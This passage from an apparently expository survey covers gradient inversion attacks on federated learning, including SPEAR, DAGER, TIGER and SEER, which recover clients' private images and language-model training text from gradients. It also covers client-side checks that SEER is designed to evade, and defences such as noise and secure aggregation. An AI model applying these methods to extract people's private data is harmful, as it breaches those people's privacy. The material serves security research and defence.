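SPEAR is fast enough for batches of 20 images. On a network with layers of 200 neurons, it recovered 99 of 100 batches up to rounding errors on each of four datasets. It took 2.6 minutes per batch to reconstruct photographs of 720 by 720 pixels, with 1.6 million values each, and the reconstructions averaged 125.6 decibels. Geiping and colleagues' attack scored 19.6 decibels on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, even with known labels. SPEAR still recovered 98% of the batches when all 20 images came from one class and so shared a label.

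With up to two billion guesses per batch, the success rate on this network fell to 63% at 24 images. The researchers put the practical limit at about 25. They could recover larger batches by using gradient matching to estimate which outputs were negative and guessing only among the corresponding rows. This recovered all ten test batches of 50 Tiny ImageNet images and, with 2,000 neurons per layer, six of ten batches of 100.

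FedAvg hinders this attack less than it hinders gradient matching. If a client trains several times on the same images, the total change in the weights is still the product of the same X and a sum of the different Ds. The zeros mostly stay in the same places, because the same images tend to activate the same rows. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 90% of the batches when the client took 50 local steps on 20 images.

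### From 25 images to 200

The successor, *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), replaces the random guesses with a search. The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it to lower the sum of the absolute values of the dot products. This sum tends to reach a low point where many of the products are zero. Each low point gives a candidate for one column of D, and repeating the search from up to a million starting points supplies the others.

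They tested the attack on fully connected networks with three hidden layers, using CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of 100 batches that the better of two search methods recovered almost perfectly (an average above 90 decibels).

| Neurons per layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
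| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 77% |

Bakarsky and colleagues describe the attack's running time as polynomial in the batch size instead of exponential. Their evidence is that, with a wide enough layer, the same number of starting points was enough for 20 images and for 150. The largest batch the attack can handle grows slightly more slowly than the layer's width. The result for 210 images also depended on the search method, since the other method recovered only 7% of the batches.

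The attack also worked on a client that went through 150 images 15 times in batches of 30. In that test, 92% of the reconstructed batches scored above 25 decibels, with an average of 63.7.

| Attack | Network | Largest batch tested successfully | Images | Fidelity | Growth with batch size n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail Party Attack | Fully connected | 256 | 64 × 64 | LPIPS 0.39 | n² unknowns |
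| Cocktail Party Attack | VGG-16 | 1,024 | ImageNet | LPIPS 0.51 | n² unknowns, plus a search for each image |
| SPEAR | Fully connected, ReLU | About 25 | Up to 720 × 720 (batches of 20) | Exact | Exponential |
| SPEAR++ | Fully connected, ReLU | 210 | 32 × 32 | Nearly exact | Polynomial |

### An attack that certifies its results

The server can use SPEAR's final check to see whether the attack succeeded, but SPEAR's algebra requires the batch to have fewer examples than each input has values. Photographs easily meet this condition, but tables of patient or customer records may not, because they may have only a few dozen columns.

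Diana and colleagues designed their 2026 attack for such data. Unlike the other attacks in this section, it needs a malicious server. The server sorts the records into slices, as it would with an imprint module, but it uses the model's own first layer. In each round, it splits the non-empty slices into narrower ones and randomly changes the last layer's weights.

These random changes let the server verify the result. Suppose a slice contains the records (1, 0) and (0, 1), and subtracting neighbouring rows gives the mixture (2, 1). In the next round, the records contribute in different proportions. If they still share a slice, the server might get (1, 3), which is not a multiple of (2, 1), so it keeps splitting. If they are in separate slices, it might get (1, 0) and (0, 3). It can combine these to make (2, 1), which proves, except in cases of probability zero, that each slice holds a single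 record. Only records in the same slice must be independent, so the batch can be larger than the number of columns.

In a test on US census records, the attack recovered all 2,048 of one client's records in 11 rounds, with no false ones, and could verify them in the twelfth. After four rounds, an earlier attack by the same group had returned nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the server could not tell which were false. Because the client's first layer had only 1,000 neurons, fewer than the number of records, the server needed several rounds, and the client had to use the same records in each.

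### Width, convolution and secure aggregation

For images that enter a fully connected ReLU layer directly, these results contradict the survey's view that honest-but-curious servers struggle with resolution and larger batches. Resolution hardly matters in this setting, and SPEAR++ can recover more images than a malicious server would by using the layer's rows as bins. With 4,000 rows and 150 images, a malicious server would expect to isolate about 96% of the images, while SPEAR++ recovered every batch of that size. With 1,000 images, the bins would still isolate 78%, but no one has shown that an honest-but-curious server can separate that many exactly with the same layer.

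Part of this gap is computational, and a better search may narrow it. The layer's width is a firmer limit, because the span of the gradient cannot contain all the inputs if the batch has more inputs than the layer has rows. SPEAR's method reaches its limit at about half the width, because each image in a batch of n must be missing from at least n − 1 rows. Gradients from other layers or later rounds could add information, but a malicious server has the simpler option of adding rows if the clients accept a changed architecture.

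Convolutional networks are harder to attack because every patch that a filter processes counts as a separate input. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has 64 filters and processes 12,544 patches of a 224 by 224 photograph. The layer's gradient has a rank of at most 64, so even one photograph provides far more inputs than an attacker can separate algebraically.

The server therefore has to work backwards from the first fully connected layer's features. Even perfect separation helps little. For 16 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, Dimitrov and colleagues raised the similarity of the recovered features from 0.939 to 0.984, but the LPIPS of the final pictures improved only from 0.388 to 0.362. Convolution, pooling and ReLU have already discarded some of the information, and *ARES* describes recovering an image from what remains as underdetermined. VGG-16 is also a favourable case because its 25,088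 features still record rough positions, whereas a ResNet-50 averages over all positions first and keeps only 2,048.

Under secure aggregation, a layer's width limits the total number of images that can be separated across all clients in a round. The 4,096 rows of VGG-16's first fully connected layer would be enough for at most 128 clients with 32 images each. Kariyappa and colleagues conclude from their batches of 1,024 that aggregation alone does not protect clients, while Dimitrov and colleagues recommend aggregating over many clients as a defence. Both can be right, depending on the size of the round. A round of 1,000 such clients contains 32,000 images, nearly eight for every row, and an honest-but-curious server cannot separate them from that layer's gradient alone.

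## Exact text recovery without altering the model

*Decepticons* needed corrupted weights and relied on position vectors and biases that Llama models do not have. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an honest-but-curious server can recover whole batches of text exactly from the ordinary gradients of GPT-2 or Llama. Its attack uses the span of the gradient, as SPEAR does for images. It also uses the fact that every token comes from a list the server already has, which has no counterpart in images.

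### Testing tokens against the gradient

An attention layer computes each token's query with a linear layer. As with SPEAR's images, the gradient of that layer's weights has the same span as the layer's input vectors if the tokens' output gradients are linearly independent and the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding dimension. In the first block, the input vectors are the tokens' embeddings, with position vectors added in GPT-2.

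Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the client's text is "dog barks", where "dog" has the embedding (1, 0, 2) and "barks" has (0, 1, 1). The gradient reveals the plane that contains both embeddings. Because text comes from a fixed vocabulary, the server can check which words have embeddings in this plane. If "cat" has the embedding (1, 1, 0), it lies 1.22 away from the plane, so the client did not use it. An unrelated embedding almost never lies in the plane.

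In a real model, the server computes the distance

‖z − Pz‖,

where z is the vector for a candidate token at a certain position and Pz is the nearest point in the span. Rounding errors keep this distance slightly above zero even for the right tokens, so Petrov and colleagues accept anything below 0.00001 in the first layer. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a server that checks 30 positions has to test about 1.5 million vectors.

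DAGER benefits from the discreteness of tokens, which hampers gradient matching. Because tokens are discrete, the server has a finite list to check, and it can rule out most of that list without computing any dummy gradients.

DAGER does not require the server to know the labels or sequence lengths, and it does not use a language model to guess likely sentences. It also does not use the gradient of the embeddings, so freezing them, which blocks Gupta and colleagues' attack, does not protect clients from DAGER.

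### Joining the tokens into sentences

The first test shows which tokens occur at each position, but not which tokens belong to the same sequence. To determine that, the server uses the second block's attention layer. At that layer, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens in its sequence, so the server can test whether a combination of tokens occurred together.

In decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama, a token takes in information only from earlier tokens, so the server can test the beginning of a sentence without knowing how it ends. Suppose a batch contains "the dog barks" and "a cat sleeps". Starting from "the", the server runs "the dog" and "the cat" through the first block and checks whether the resulting vectors lie in the span of the second layer's gradient. Only the vectors for "the dog" do, so the server next tests "the dog barks" and "the dog sleeps", and it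 keeps adding tokens until none fits.

With eight sequences of 20 tokens and eight candidates per position, this takes at most 64 tests per position, or 1,280 in total. Testing every possible sequence would take 8²⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁸. In practice, some wrong tokens pass the first test. In a GPT-2 batch of 32 sequences with 391 tokens, the first test reduced the vocabulary to fewer than 300 possible first tokens, and the second narrowed these to the correct 32.

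Llama models add position information inside the attention layer, so the first test gives the server one pool of tokens for all positions. The server has to try every token in the pool at every position. This takes longer, but the second test still finds the right order because the first block's attention has already added the positions.

Text is much harder to recover from encoders such as BERT. Each token's representation depends on the whole sequence, so the server must guess the entire sequence before it can test any word. Petrov and colleagues shorten the search by finding the tokens that mark the end of a sequence, which gives the lengths. They recover the shortest sequences first and remove their tokens from the pool. They also keep only as many candidates per position as there are sequences, and test at most ten million combinations. With one sequence, there is only one candidate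 per position and recovery is exact. With eight sequences of 20 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸ possible combinations, so the search covers only a tiny fraction of them.

### How much text DAGER recovers

Petrov and colleagues mainly tested binary text classifiers. They used single sentences from CoLA (typically 4 to 9 words), film review phrases from SST-2 (4 to 13 words) and longer ones from Rotten Tomatoes (10 to 27 words). The table gives ROUGE-1 for batches of eight, averaged over 100 batches.

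| Model and texts | TAG | LAMP | DAGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 5.3 | 8.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 6.1 | 6.8 | 100.0 |
| BERT, CoLA | 45.9 | 52.9 | 67.8 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 50.4 | 56.9 | 74.1 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 25.4 | 27.3 | 37.1 |

On GPT-2, DAGER also recovered the word order, with a ROUGE-2 of 99.9 on Rotten Tomatoes. On BERT, it did better than the older attacks, but its recovery was far from exact, and the longest texts were the hardest. It was also faster on GPT-2, taking about two minutes for a batch of eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, compared with nearly two hours on BERT.

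Larger batches separate the two decoders:

| Texts and model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 |
| CoLA, Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2, GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| SST-2, Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GPT-2 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

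Llama-2 leaks more than GPT-2, although it is about 50 times the size. The attack is slower on Llama-2, taking 1.6 to 5.2 hours for a batch of 128 texts on one GPU, depending on their length.

DAGER also perfectly recovered single 512-token passages from European Court of Human Rights cases on GPT-2, where LAMP scored 10.1. Fowl and colleagues had corrupted the model's weights and placed 93.4% of the tokens correctly in a GPT-2 sequence of the same length. The texts and measures differ, but a server gains little at this length by tampering with the model.

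The attack also works on models trained to predict the next token, with scores above 99 on GPT-2 for batches of 16 and 32. It does not recover the last token of each sequence, which the model must predict but never receives as input.

Local training weakens DAGER only slightly. As long as the embeddings stay fixed, the same vectors enter the first block at every local step, so the total change in the weights has the same span as a single gradient. The vectors that enter the second block change only slightly if the learning rate is small. In one test on GPT-2, a client trained for ten epochs on 16 Rotten Tomatoes reviews in batches of four (40 local steps), and DAGER still scored 95.4. Raising the learning rate fivefold, to 0.0005, lowered the score to 84.2.

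### The token limit

DAGER works only if the total number of tokens in the batch is below the embedding dimension. In the example with three-number embeddings, three independent tokens would span the whole space. Every word in the vocabulary would then lie in the span and pass the test.

This explains where GPT-2 fails in the table above. Its embedding dimension is 768, which allows 12 tokens per sequence in a batch of 64 and six in a batch of 128. CoLA sentences mostly fit within 12 tokens but not within six, while Rotten Tomatoes reviews usually exceed 12. Llama-2 7B has an embedding dimension of 4,096, which allows 32 tokens per sequence in a batch of 128, enough for most texts in all three datasets.

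Near the limit, the server can discard the weakest directions of the gradient and keep at most 748 of the 768. The remaining directions no longer span the whole space, so the test can again exclude some tokens. This raised the score for 128 CoLA sentences from 0 to 30.3. Even with this change, the score on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 98.0 to 2.8 when the batch size doubled, although Petrov and colleagues write that the attack's effectiveness decreases only gradually beyond the limit.

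They also consider the limit almost always satisfied in practice, which is plausible for short messages. But GPT-2 accepts sequences of up to 1,024 tokens and Llama-2 up to 4,096, so a single maximum-length document reaches the limit in either model.

Under FedSGD, secure aggregation adds other clients' tokens to the count, because the sum of their updates is equivalent to one large-batch update. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, tested this equivalence with their own attack and got consistent results in both settings. The table shows how many 30-token messages fit below the limit, and how many clients that represents at eight messages each.

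| Model | Embedding dimension | Messages | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 25 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 42 | 5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 136 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8,192 | 273 | 34 |

A round of 1,000 phones with one 30-token message each contains 30,000 tokens, nearly four times the limit of the largest model in the table. Secure aggregation over this round would stop DAGER. A project among ten hospitals that each use eight short notes per step would stay below Llama-2's limit, so the server could still recover every note, but not which hospital it came from. Without secure aggregation, the server attacks each client's update separately, so the number of clients makes no difference.

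A malicious server can handle more tokens. In GPT-2, *Decepticons* uses 48 times as many bins as an embedding has dimensions. The bins also fill gradually as tokens are added, whereas DAGER's test abruptly loses nearly all its power.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) lowers the limit on tokens per batch. The client leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the layer uses W₀ + AB. If A has r columns, A's gradient has a rank of at most r, so the batch must have fewer than r tokens. Petrov and colleagues scored 94.8 with r = 256, which is enough for eight messages of 30 tokens. With r = 16, even one such message would be too long. The server also has to wait a few steps, because B normally starts at zero, which makes A's gradient zero at first.

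### Attempts to pass the limit

An attack has to use more than the span of one or two layers to get beyond the limit. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) does this with gradient matching. It adjusts dummy embeddings to reduce the mismatch between their gradient and the client's, and penalizes embeddings that lie outside the first layer's span. Once the span fills the space, the penalty no longer guides the search, but the mismatch still does because it covers the gradients of all the layers.

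This search finds words but often not their order. The attack therefore rebuilds each sentence from the first token onward. At each position, it tries every recovered token and keeps the one that makes the partial sentence's gradient closest in direction to the client's gradient. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on GPT-2 by batch size.

| Texts and attack | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
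| CoLA, DAGER | 100 | 91.2 | 86.3 | 24.2 |
| CoLA, FedSpy-LLM | 93.2 | 63.6 | 47.7 | 33.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DAGER | 92.2 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, FedSpy-LLM | 87.0 | 65.8 | 36.5 | 27.8 |
| Clinical notes, DAGER | 71.2 | 41.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Clinical notes, FedSpy-LLM | 77.0 | 53.6 | 18.4 | 20.2 |

FedSpy-LLM recovers only part of the text in cases where DAGER recovers none. On 64 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it matched about a third of the words and 29.1% of the word pairs. On CoLA, DAGER performs better for batches of up to 64.

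The comparison also gives DAGER a lower score than the original tests did, 75.3 instead of 98.0 on 32 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Some of the scores for FedSpy-LLM are hard to reconcile. For 64 CoLA sentences, Meerza and colleagues report a ROUGE-2 of 42.8 but a ROUGE-L of only 6.9. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences have in common, and any shared word pair is already a sequence of two. In sentences this short, a single shared pair should give a much higher ROUGE-L.

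FedSpy-LLM has a smaller advantage under low-rank fine-tuning. With four CoLA sentences on Llama-2, it scored 55.7 and DAGER scored 48.7. When the client trained all the weights, they scored 96.6 and 100, respectively.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tests whole sentences. The attack ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradients of separate parts of the attention layer, without a strict cut-off. It then combines the best tokens into many candidate sentences, guided partly by the language model's estimate of fluency. Finally, the server computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the client's.

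Suppose the client's gradient is (2, 3) and three candidate sentences have the gradients (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, −1). The second candidate's gradient is best aligned with the client's, so the server picks that candidate and subtracts (0, 3). The remainder, (2, 0), equals the first candidate's gradient, so the batch contained the first two sentences but not the third. Real gradients have millions or billions of entries, so the server can distinguish sentences even when the batch has more tokens than an embedding has dimensions. However, the correct sentences must be among the candidates, and the server still uses the first two attention layers to propose them.

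SOMP's largest gains were on IMDB film reviews, which Li and Li cut off at 512 tokens. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for batches of eight.

| Model and texts | GRAB | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B, IMDB | 19.7 | 69.3 | 88.4 |
| GPT-J-6B, CoLA | 53.5 | 94.8 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 16.9 | 68.2 | 87.4 |
| GPT-2, CoLA | 73.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

GRAB is the gradient-matching attack by Feng and colleagues. For 16 IMDB reviews on GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, but elsewhere in the paper they label the same table's IMDB scores for smaller batches ROUGE-2.

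Li and Li do not state how many tokens each batch contained, so it is hard to tell from these tests how far SOMP gets past the limit. Eight reviews of 512 tokens would total 4,096, more than five times GPT-2's limit, and DAGER should then recover almost nothing. DAGER's score of 68.2 suggests that the reviews were much shorter than 512 tokens or that this version of DAGER differs from the original.

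The better evidence comes from batches of 128 IMDB reviews on GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B. Both models have an embedding dimension of 4,096, so a batch would exceed the limit unless its reviews averaged fewer than 32 tokens, which is very short for IMDB. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from these batches, and they plot the scores as curves. SOMP therefore probably works beyond the limit, but with errors, and Li and Li do not claim that it guarantees recovery.

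### Encoders and dropout

FedSpy-LLM also helps with encoders, where DAGER has too many combinations to search. On BERT, FedSpy-LLM scored 61.9 for eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 54.4 for 16, while DAGER scored 32.3 and 9.7.

Feng and colleagues designed GRAB for BERT and similar encoders under ordinary training conditions, including dropout. Earlier researchers had turned dropout off in their tests, but an honest-but-curious server cannot make clients do so. GRAB optimizes the dropout mask, the pattern of switched-off values, together with the dummy embeddings. It alternates this with a search over the order of the recovered tokens, keeping the four best arrangements at each step. Because the search includes the padding token, GRAB can also work out where a sentence ends.

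GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the text. Its largest lead over LAMP was 28.9% under the easier conditions of earlier studies and 48.5% with dropout and frozen embeddings. In one example, it recovered "was the child running to the car?" as "was running to the car the child?". GRAB has no fixed token limit because it matches gradients, and Feng and colleagues tested batches of up to 128. But their main tests used short sentences, and when Li and Li ran GRAB on decoders, its scores fell steeply for longer texts.

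Dropout should also disrupt DAGER, because the server has to reproduce the vectors that entered the client's attention layers, and dropout changes them at random. Llama models normally do not use dropout.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test with a gradual search. The server starts from random vectors that resemble typical embeddings, moves them closer to the span of the gradient using the first 15 layers together, then replaces each vector with the nearest token. It still works through each sentence from left to right on decoders, but adjusts all the tokens at once on encoders.

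When the server adjusts everything at once, it can recover the same sentence several times, since every copy lies in the span. TIGER therefore also requires the recovered vectors to cover the whole span. Without this condition, ROUGE-1 for four sequences on an encoder fell from 72.2 to 41.4, and in three of ten attacks all four reconstructions were copies of the same sequence.

The encoder in these tests, EmbeddingGemma-300M, adds position information inside the attention layer, as Llama does, so DAGER's first test would give only an unordered pool of tokens. For two sequences of 16 tokens, that pool would have about 10³⁵ possible arrangements, too many to search. For 16 sequences of 16 tokens, TIGER scored a ROUGE-1 of 60.3, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. In a single sequence of 256 tokens, TIGER recovered many of the words (ROUGE-1 of 64.5) but rarely their order (ROUGE-L of 26.5).

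TIGER does not overcome the token limit. Kalikman and colleagues expect its signal to weaken as the number of tokens approaches the embedding dimension, and the largest batches they tested had only 256 tokens. TIGER also requires the server to know the number of sequences and their lengths, which DAGER can work out.

### Noise and rounding

DAGER's test needs precise gradients because random noise gives the gradient full rank and moves the correct tokens slightly out of the true span. The table gives ROUGE-1 for a single sequence when the client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient. The GPT-2 experiments used Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and those on Gemma-3-4B, a Google decoder, used 16 tokens of Wikipedia text.

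| Noise σ | GPT-2, DAGER | GPT-2, SOMP | Gemma, DAGER | Gemma, TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| 0.00005 | 46.9 | 55.9 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| 0.0001 | 20.7 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 94.1 |
| 0.0005 | 5.6 | 9.6 | – | – |
| 0.001 | – | – | 0.0 | 71.1 |

The two columns for DAGER differ partly because Petrov and colleagues adapted the attack to noise by averaging the distances over several layers and keeping a fixed number of directions. Kalikman and colleagues kept the strict threshold in the first layer and loosened only the one in the second. The claim that TIGER is the first attack to succeed against this kind of noise is therefore overstated, although TIGER clearly tolerates more noise than DAGER's threshold tests do.

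The same σ may also disturb one model much more than another. For GPT-2, noise of 0.001 lowered the trained classifier's accuracy from over 87% to below 80%, but half that much was enough to stop both attacks. Gemma's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. A client training Gemma could therefore add noise of 0.001 without harming the model and still leak most of a short sentence. Larger batches helped protect the text. With eight sequences and the same noise, TIGER's score fell to 19.4.

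Rounding can have a similar effect. Many systems store gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits. On four sequences from Gemma, rounding to BF16 lowered TIGER's score from 99.1 to 94.5 and DAGER's to zero. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for a 16-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B with batches of 32. They describe the model as quantised, whereas Kalikman and colleagues rounded the gradient, which may explain the difference.

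## Whether clients can detect or blunt the attacks

An honest-but-curious server sends out the correct model, so clients cannot catch it by inspecting what they receive. Most malicious servers have to alter the model, and a client that notices can leave the round before uploading anything. Many earlier papers raised this possibility, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) was the first to study it closely. It argues that clients can detect all the earlier attacks of the two main types, those that separate a batch and those that isolate one example, and presents a new attack that is harder to detect.

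### What a client can check

Some client software rejects added layers even though it wasn't designed to block attacks. It often loads the server's weights into its own copy of the model. If the weights include an extra layer, common frameworks such as PyTorch either report an error or ignore the layer, as Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil*. Either response would stop an imprint module or LOKI, unless the server also supplies the architecture.

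A client can also look for unusual weights. In most convolutional networks, trap weights work only if the earlier filters pass the image through unchanged. To find such filters, the client divides the largest entry of each first-layer filter by the sum of the others, ignoring signs. A filter with nine equal weights scores 1/8, while a pass-through filter scores infinity because it has only one nonzero entry. Garov and colleagues measured eight snapshots of an honestly trained network, and all scored below 0.3. Fishing and *Decepticons* also leave visible patterns, such as rows of zeros in the last layer or attention queries that don't depend on the text.

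Fowl and colleagues expected imprint modules to be harder to find because a server could shuffle the rows, mix in ordinary ones and let the layer train normally until the round of the attack. A client would therefore have to check the weights in every round. But in an undisguised module that Wang and Li plotted, all 128 bins had the same weights. Shuffling does not remove such duplicates, so a program that compares rows should still find them.

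Garov and colleagues considered this weakness permanent because they thought a server had to add a layer or use pass-through filters to read images from a fully connected layer of a convolutional network. Scale-MIA later avoided both by recovering features and decoding them into images. The filter check would probably miss this attack, but the attack's bins should still leave a pattern in the linear layers.

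The client's own gradients provide another check. Before averaging, the client knows the gradient gᵢ of each example in its batch. For each layer, Garov and colleagues calculate

D-SNR = maxᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ / (Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖ − maxᵢ ‖gᵢ‖),

and take the highest value across layers. D-SNR stands for disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio. Four gradients of equal length give 1/3, while lengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 3. Under fishing, all but one of the gradients can be zero, which makes the ratio infinite. Garov and colleagues weakened the fishing attack step by step to see whether it could escape notice. Whenever it still recovered an image, the ratio was unusually high, and whenever the ratio looked ordinary, the attack failed.

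Ordinary models occasionally have high ratios too, for instance when they overfit. Garov and colleagues consider these alarms useful because such a model exposes one example even if nobody intended it to. The ratio can therefore also warn a client about an honest-but-curious server. However, SPEAR and DAGER do not need one example to dominate, so a low ratio does not mean a client is safe from them.

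D-SNR also fails to detect imprint modules. When Wang and Li added one to a ResNet-18, D-SNR stayed close to 0, far below the alarm threshold of 1. The module separates many images without making any one of them dominate the gradient, but Wang and Li note that the calculation may also have left out the inserted layer.

| Check | Attacks it should expose | Attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Imprint modules, LOKI | Any attack that changes only weights |
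| Weights | Trap weights in convolutional networks, fishing, *Decepticons* | Models altered by ordinary training methods |
| Own gradients | Fishing | Imprint modules, SPEAR, DAGER |

None of these checks detects fake clients, because a server can fill a round with them without altering the model. The checks also have to run in software that the server's operator does not control, because a company that supplies both the server and the app could leave them out.

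False alarms are also a problem, because a client that skips honest rounds contributes nothing to training in those rounds. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports high detection rates for its client-side checks, but false-positive rates reached 33.9% and 24.3% in some tests with ten clients, mainly because of a check on the training loss. Clients that take part only occasionally are harder to protect, because the model changes a lot between their rounds. In tests where 30% of clients took part in each round, the checks still distinguished these changes from an attack by comparing the model with a randomly initialised one.

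### An attack designed to avoid detection

In SEER, Garov and colleagues' own attack, the server uses its own images to train the shared model together with a decoder, rather than adding layers or setting weights by hand. The decoder learns to cancel the contributions of all images in a batch except one with a chosen property, such as the brightest, and to turn what remains into a picture. The client's gradients look ordinary because the separation happens only in the decoder, which the client never sees.

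The attack needs neither labels nor batch statistics, but it benefits from batch normalisation, which makes each image's features depend on the rest of the batch. The model can therefore learn to single out the brightest image in that batch. With a fixed cut-off, as in the fishing attack, exactly one image qualifies in about 37% of large batches. SEER raised this to over 90%.

The table gives the share of batches from which SEER recovered an image with a PSNR above 19 decibels, and the average PSNR over all batches. The network was a ResNet-18.

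| Batch size | CIFAR-10, brightest image | PSNR | CIFAR-100, reddest image | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 89.4% | 27.2 | 97.1% | 29.0 |
| 128 | 94.2% | 28.2 | 97.4% | 29.3 |
| 256 | 93.5% | 28.5 | 97.7% | 28.6 |
| 512 | 87.8% | 23.2 | 98.6% | 30.5 |

These percentages are shares of batches, not images. SEER recovers at most one image per batch, so even a 100% success rate at a batch size of 512 would leave 511 images in each batch hidden. On ImageNet photographs in batches of 64, it succeeded in 82.1% of batches, with an average of 21.9 decibels. Under secure aggregation with eight clients, it succeeded in 41 to 52% of rounds on CIFAR-10.

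The server's own images do not have to closely match the clients' images. A model and decoder trained on CIFAR-10 also worked on 98% of batches of skin lesion photographs and 80% of batches from Tiny ImageNet. Preparing the attack took up to seven days on one GPU for small images and 14 days for ImageNet.

Garov and colleagues compared SEER with earlier attacks on 100 batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, using the filter and gradient checks.

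| Attack | Successful | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| LOKI | 100% | 0% |
| Fishing, strongest version tested | 77% | 4% |
| Fishing, weakest version tested | 8% | 1% |
| SEER | 90% | 90% |

SEER passes both checks in the last row, but the researchers devised those checks themselves and designed SEER to pass them. The result shows that these two checks are not enough. Other checks might still detect SEER.

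If clients run the checks, detection offsets much of the malicious server's advantage in how many images it can recover. LOKI can recover thousands of images from one summed update, but it leaves obvious traces. SEER avoids those traces but recovers only one image at a time. Recovering even one image is a serious breach for the person in it, and the server can repeat the attack in later rounds.

### Wang and Li's reply

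Wang and Li, at the University of Toronto, argue that attacks by malicious servers cannot be both highly effective and well hidden under realistic conditions. They also propose a check that runs before normal training in each round. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and tracks the mean, spread and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in the layers that attacks usually target: the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer, and the first and last attention layers. It also tracks the outputs of up to three batch-normalisation layers to help detect the SEER attack.

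The client then compares each new value x with the earlier ones by calculating

Z = (x − μ) / s,

where μ is their mean and s their standard deviation. If any Z exceeds a threshold, the client skips the round. The whole check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so phones would probably need longer.

Wang and Li report detection results only for fishing, not for SEER, although they present their check as a defence against all known attacks of this kind. One step after the fishing attack altered a ResNet-18, the mean of the biases in its last layer had a Z of about 97 billion. In an honestly trained ResNet-18, the highest Z values stayed below 4,000. The Z for the spread of the last layer's weights reached only 2,160, within this ordinary range, so the attack was detectable from the biases. The paper gives no rates for false alarms or missed attacks.

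Their argument that SEER is impractical does not depend on the check. Many newer networks have replaced batch normalisation with methods that treat each example separately, and it suits federated learning poorly because clients with different data end up with different statistics. Without batch normalisation, SEER cannot single out the brightest image in each batch. But by Wang and Li's own derivation, the chance of isolating one image then falls only to about 37%, so a server could still expect to isolate an image about once every three rounds if the rest of the attack works. Valadi and colleagues also warn that older networks remain in use, especially in medicine.

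Local training is the stronger objection to SEER, which Garov and colleagues designed for FedSGD. Under FedAvg, the weights change at every local step, but SEER's decoder works only for weights close to the ones it was trained with. Wang and Li point out that SEER already became much less effective after five rounds of FedSGD. They expect many local steps to weaken it more, which is plausible, but they did not measure this.

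### How noise differs from aggregation

A client can also limit what its update reveals. Secure aggregation combines a client's update with others, so it protects the client only if the others contribute something the server does not know. A malicious server can get around this by forcing the other clients' gradients to zero or by filling the round with fake clients that it controls. Differential privacy does not depend on anyone else if each client adds all the noise it needs.

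The client first clips the gradient of each example, which means scaling it down if it is longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation proportional to C. Suppose a malicious server magnifies one example's gradient to a length of 300. With a limit of 3, the client divides it by 100, and the noise is as strong as it would be for any other model. In formal terms, a procedure M is differentially private if

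P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including a record makes no output more than about 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who cannot tell whether a record was present cannot reliably reconstruct it either.

The differential privacy guarantee holds for any weights the server chooses, but not for every kind of layer. With batch normalisation, each example also changes the gradients of the others, so clipping each example's gradient does not fully limit that example's influence. The guarantee is also weak if ε is large, and studies of gradient inversion often report the strength of the noise but not ε.

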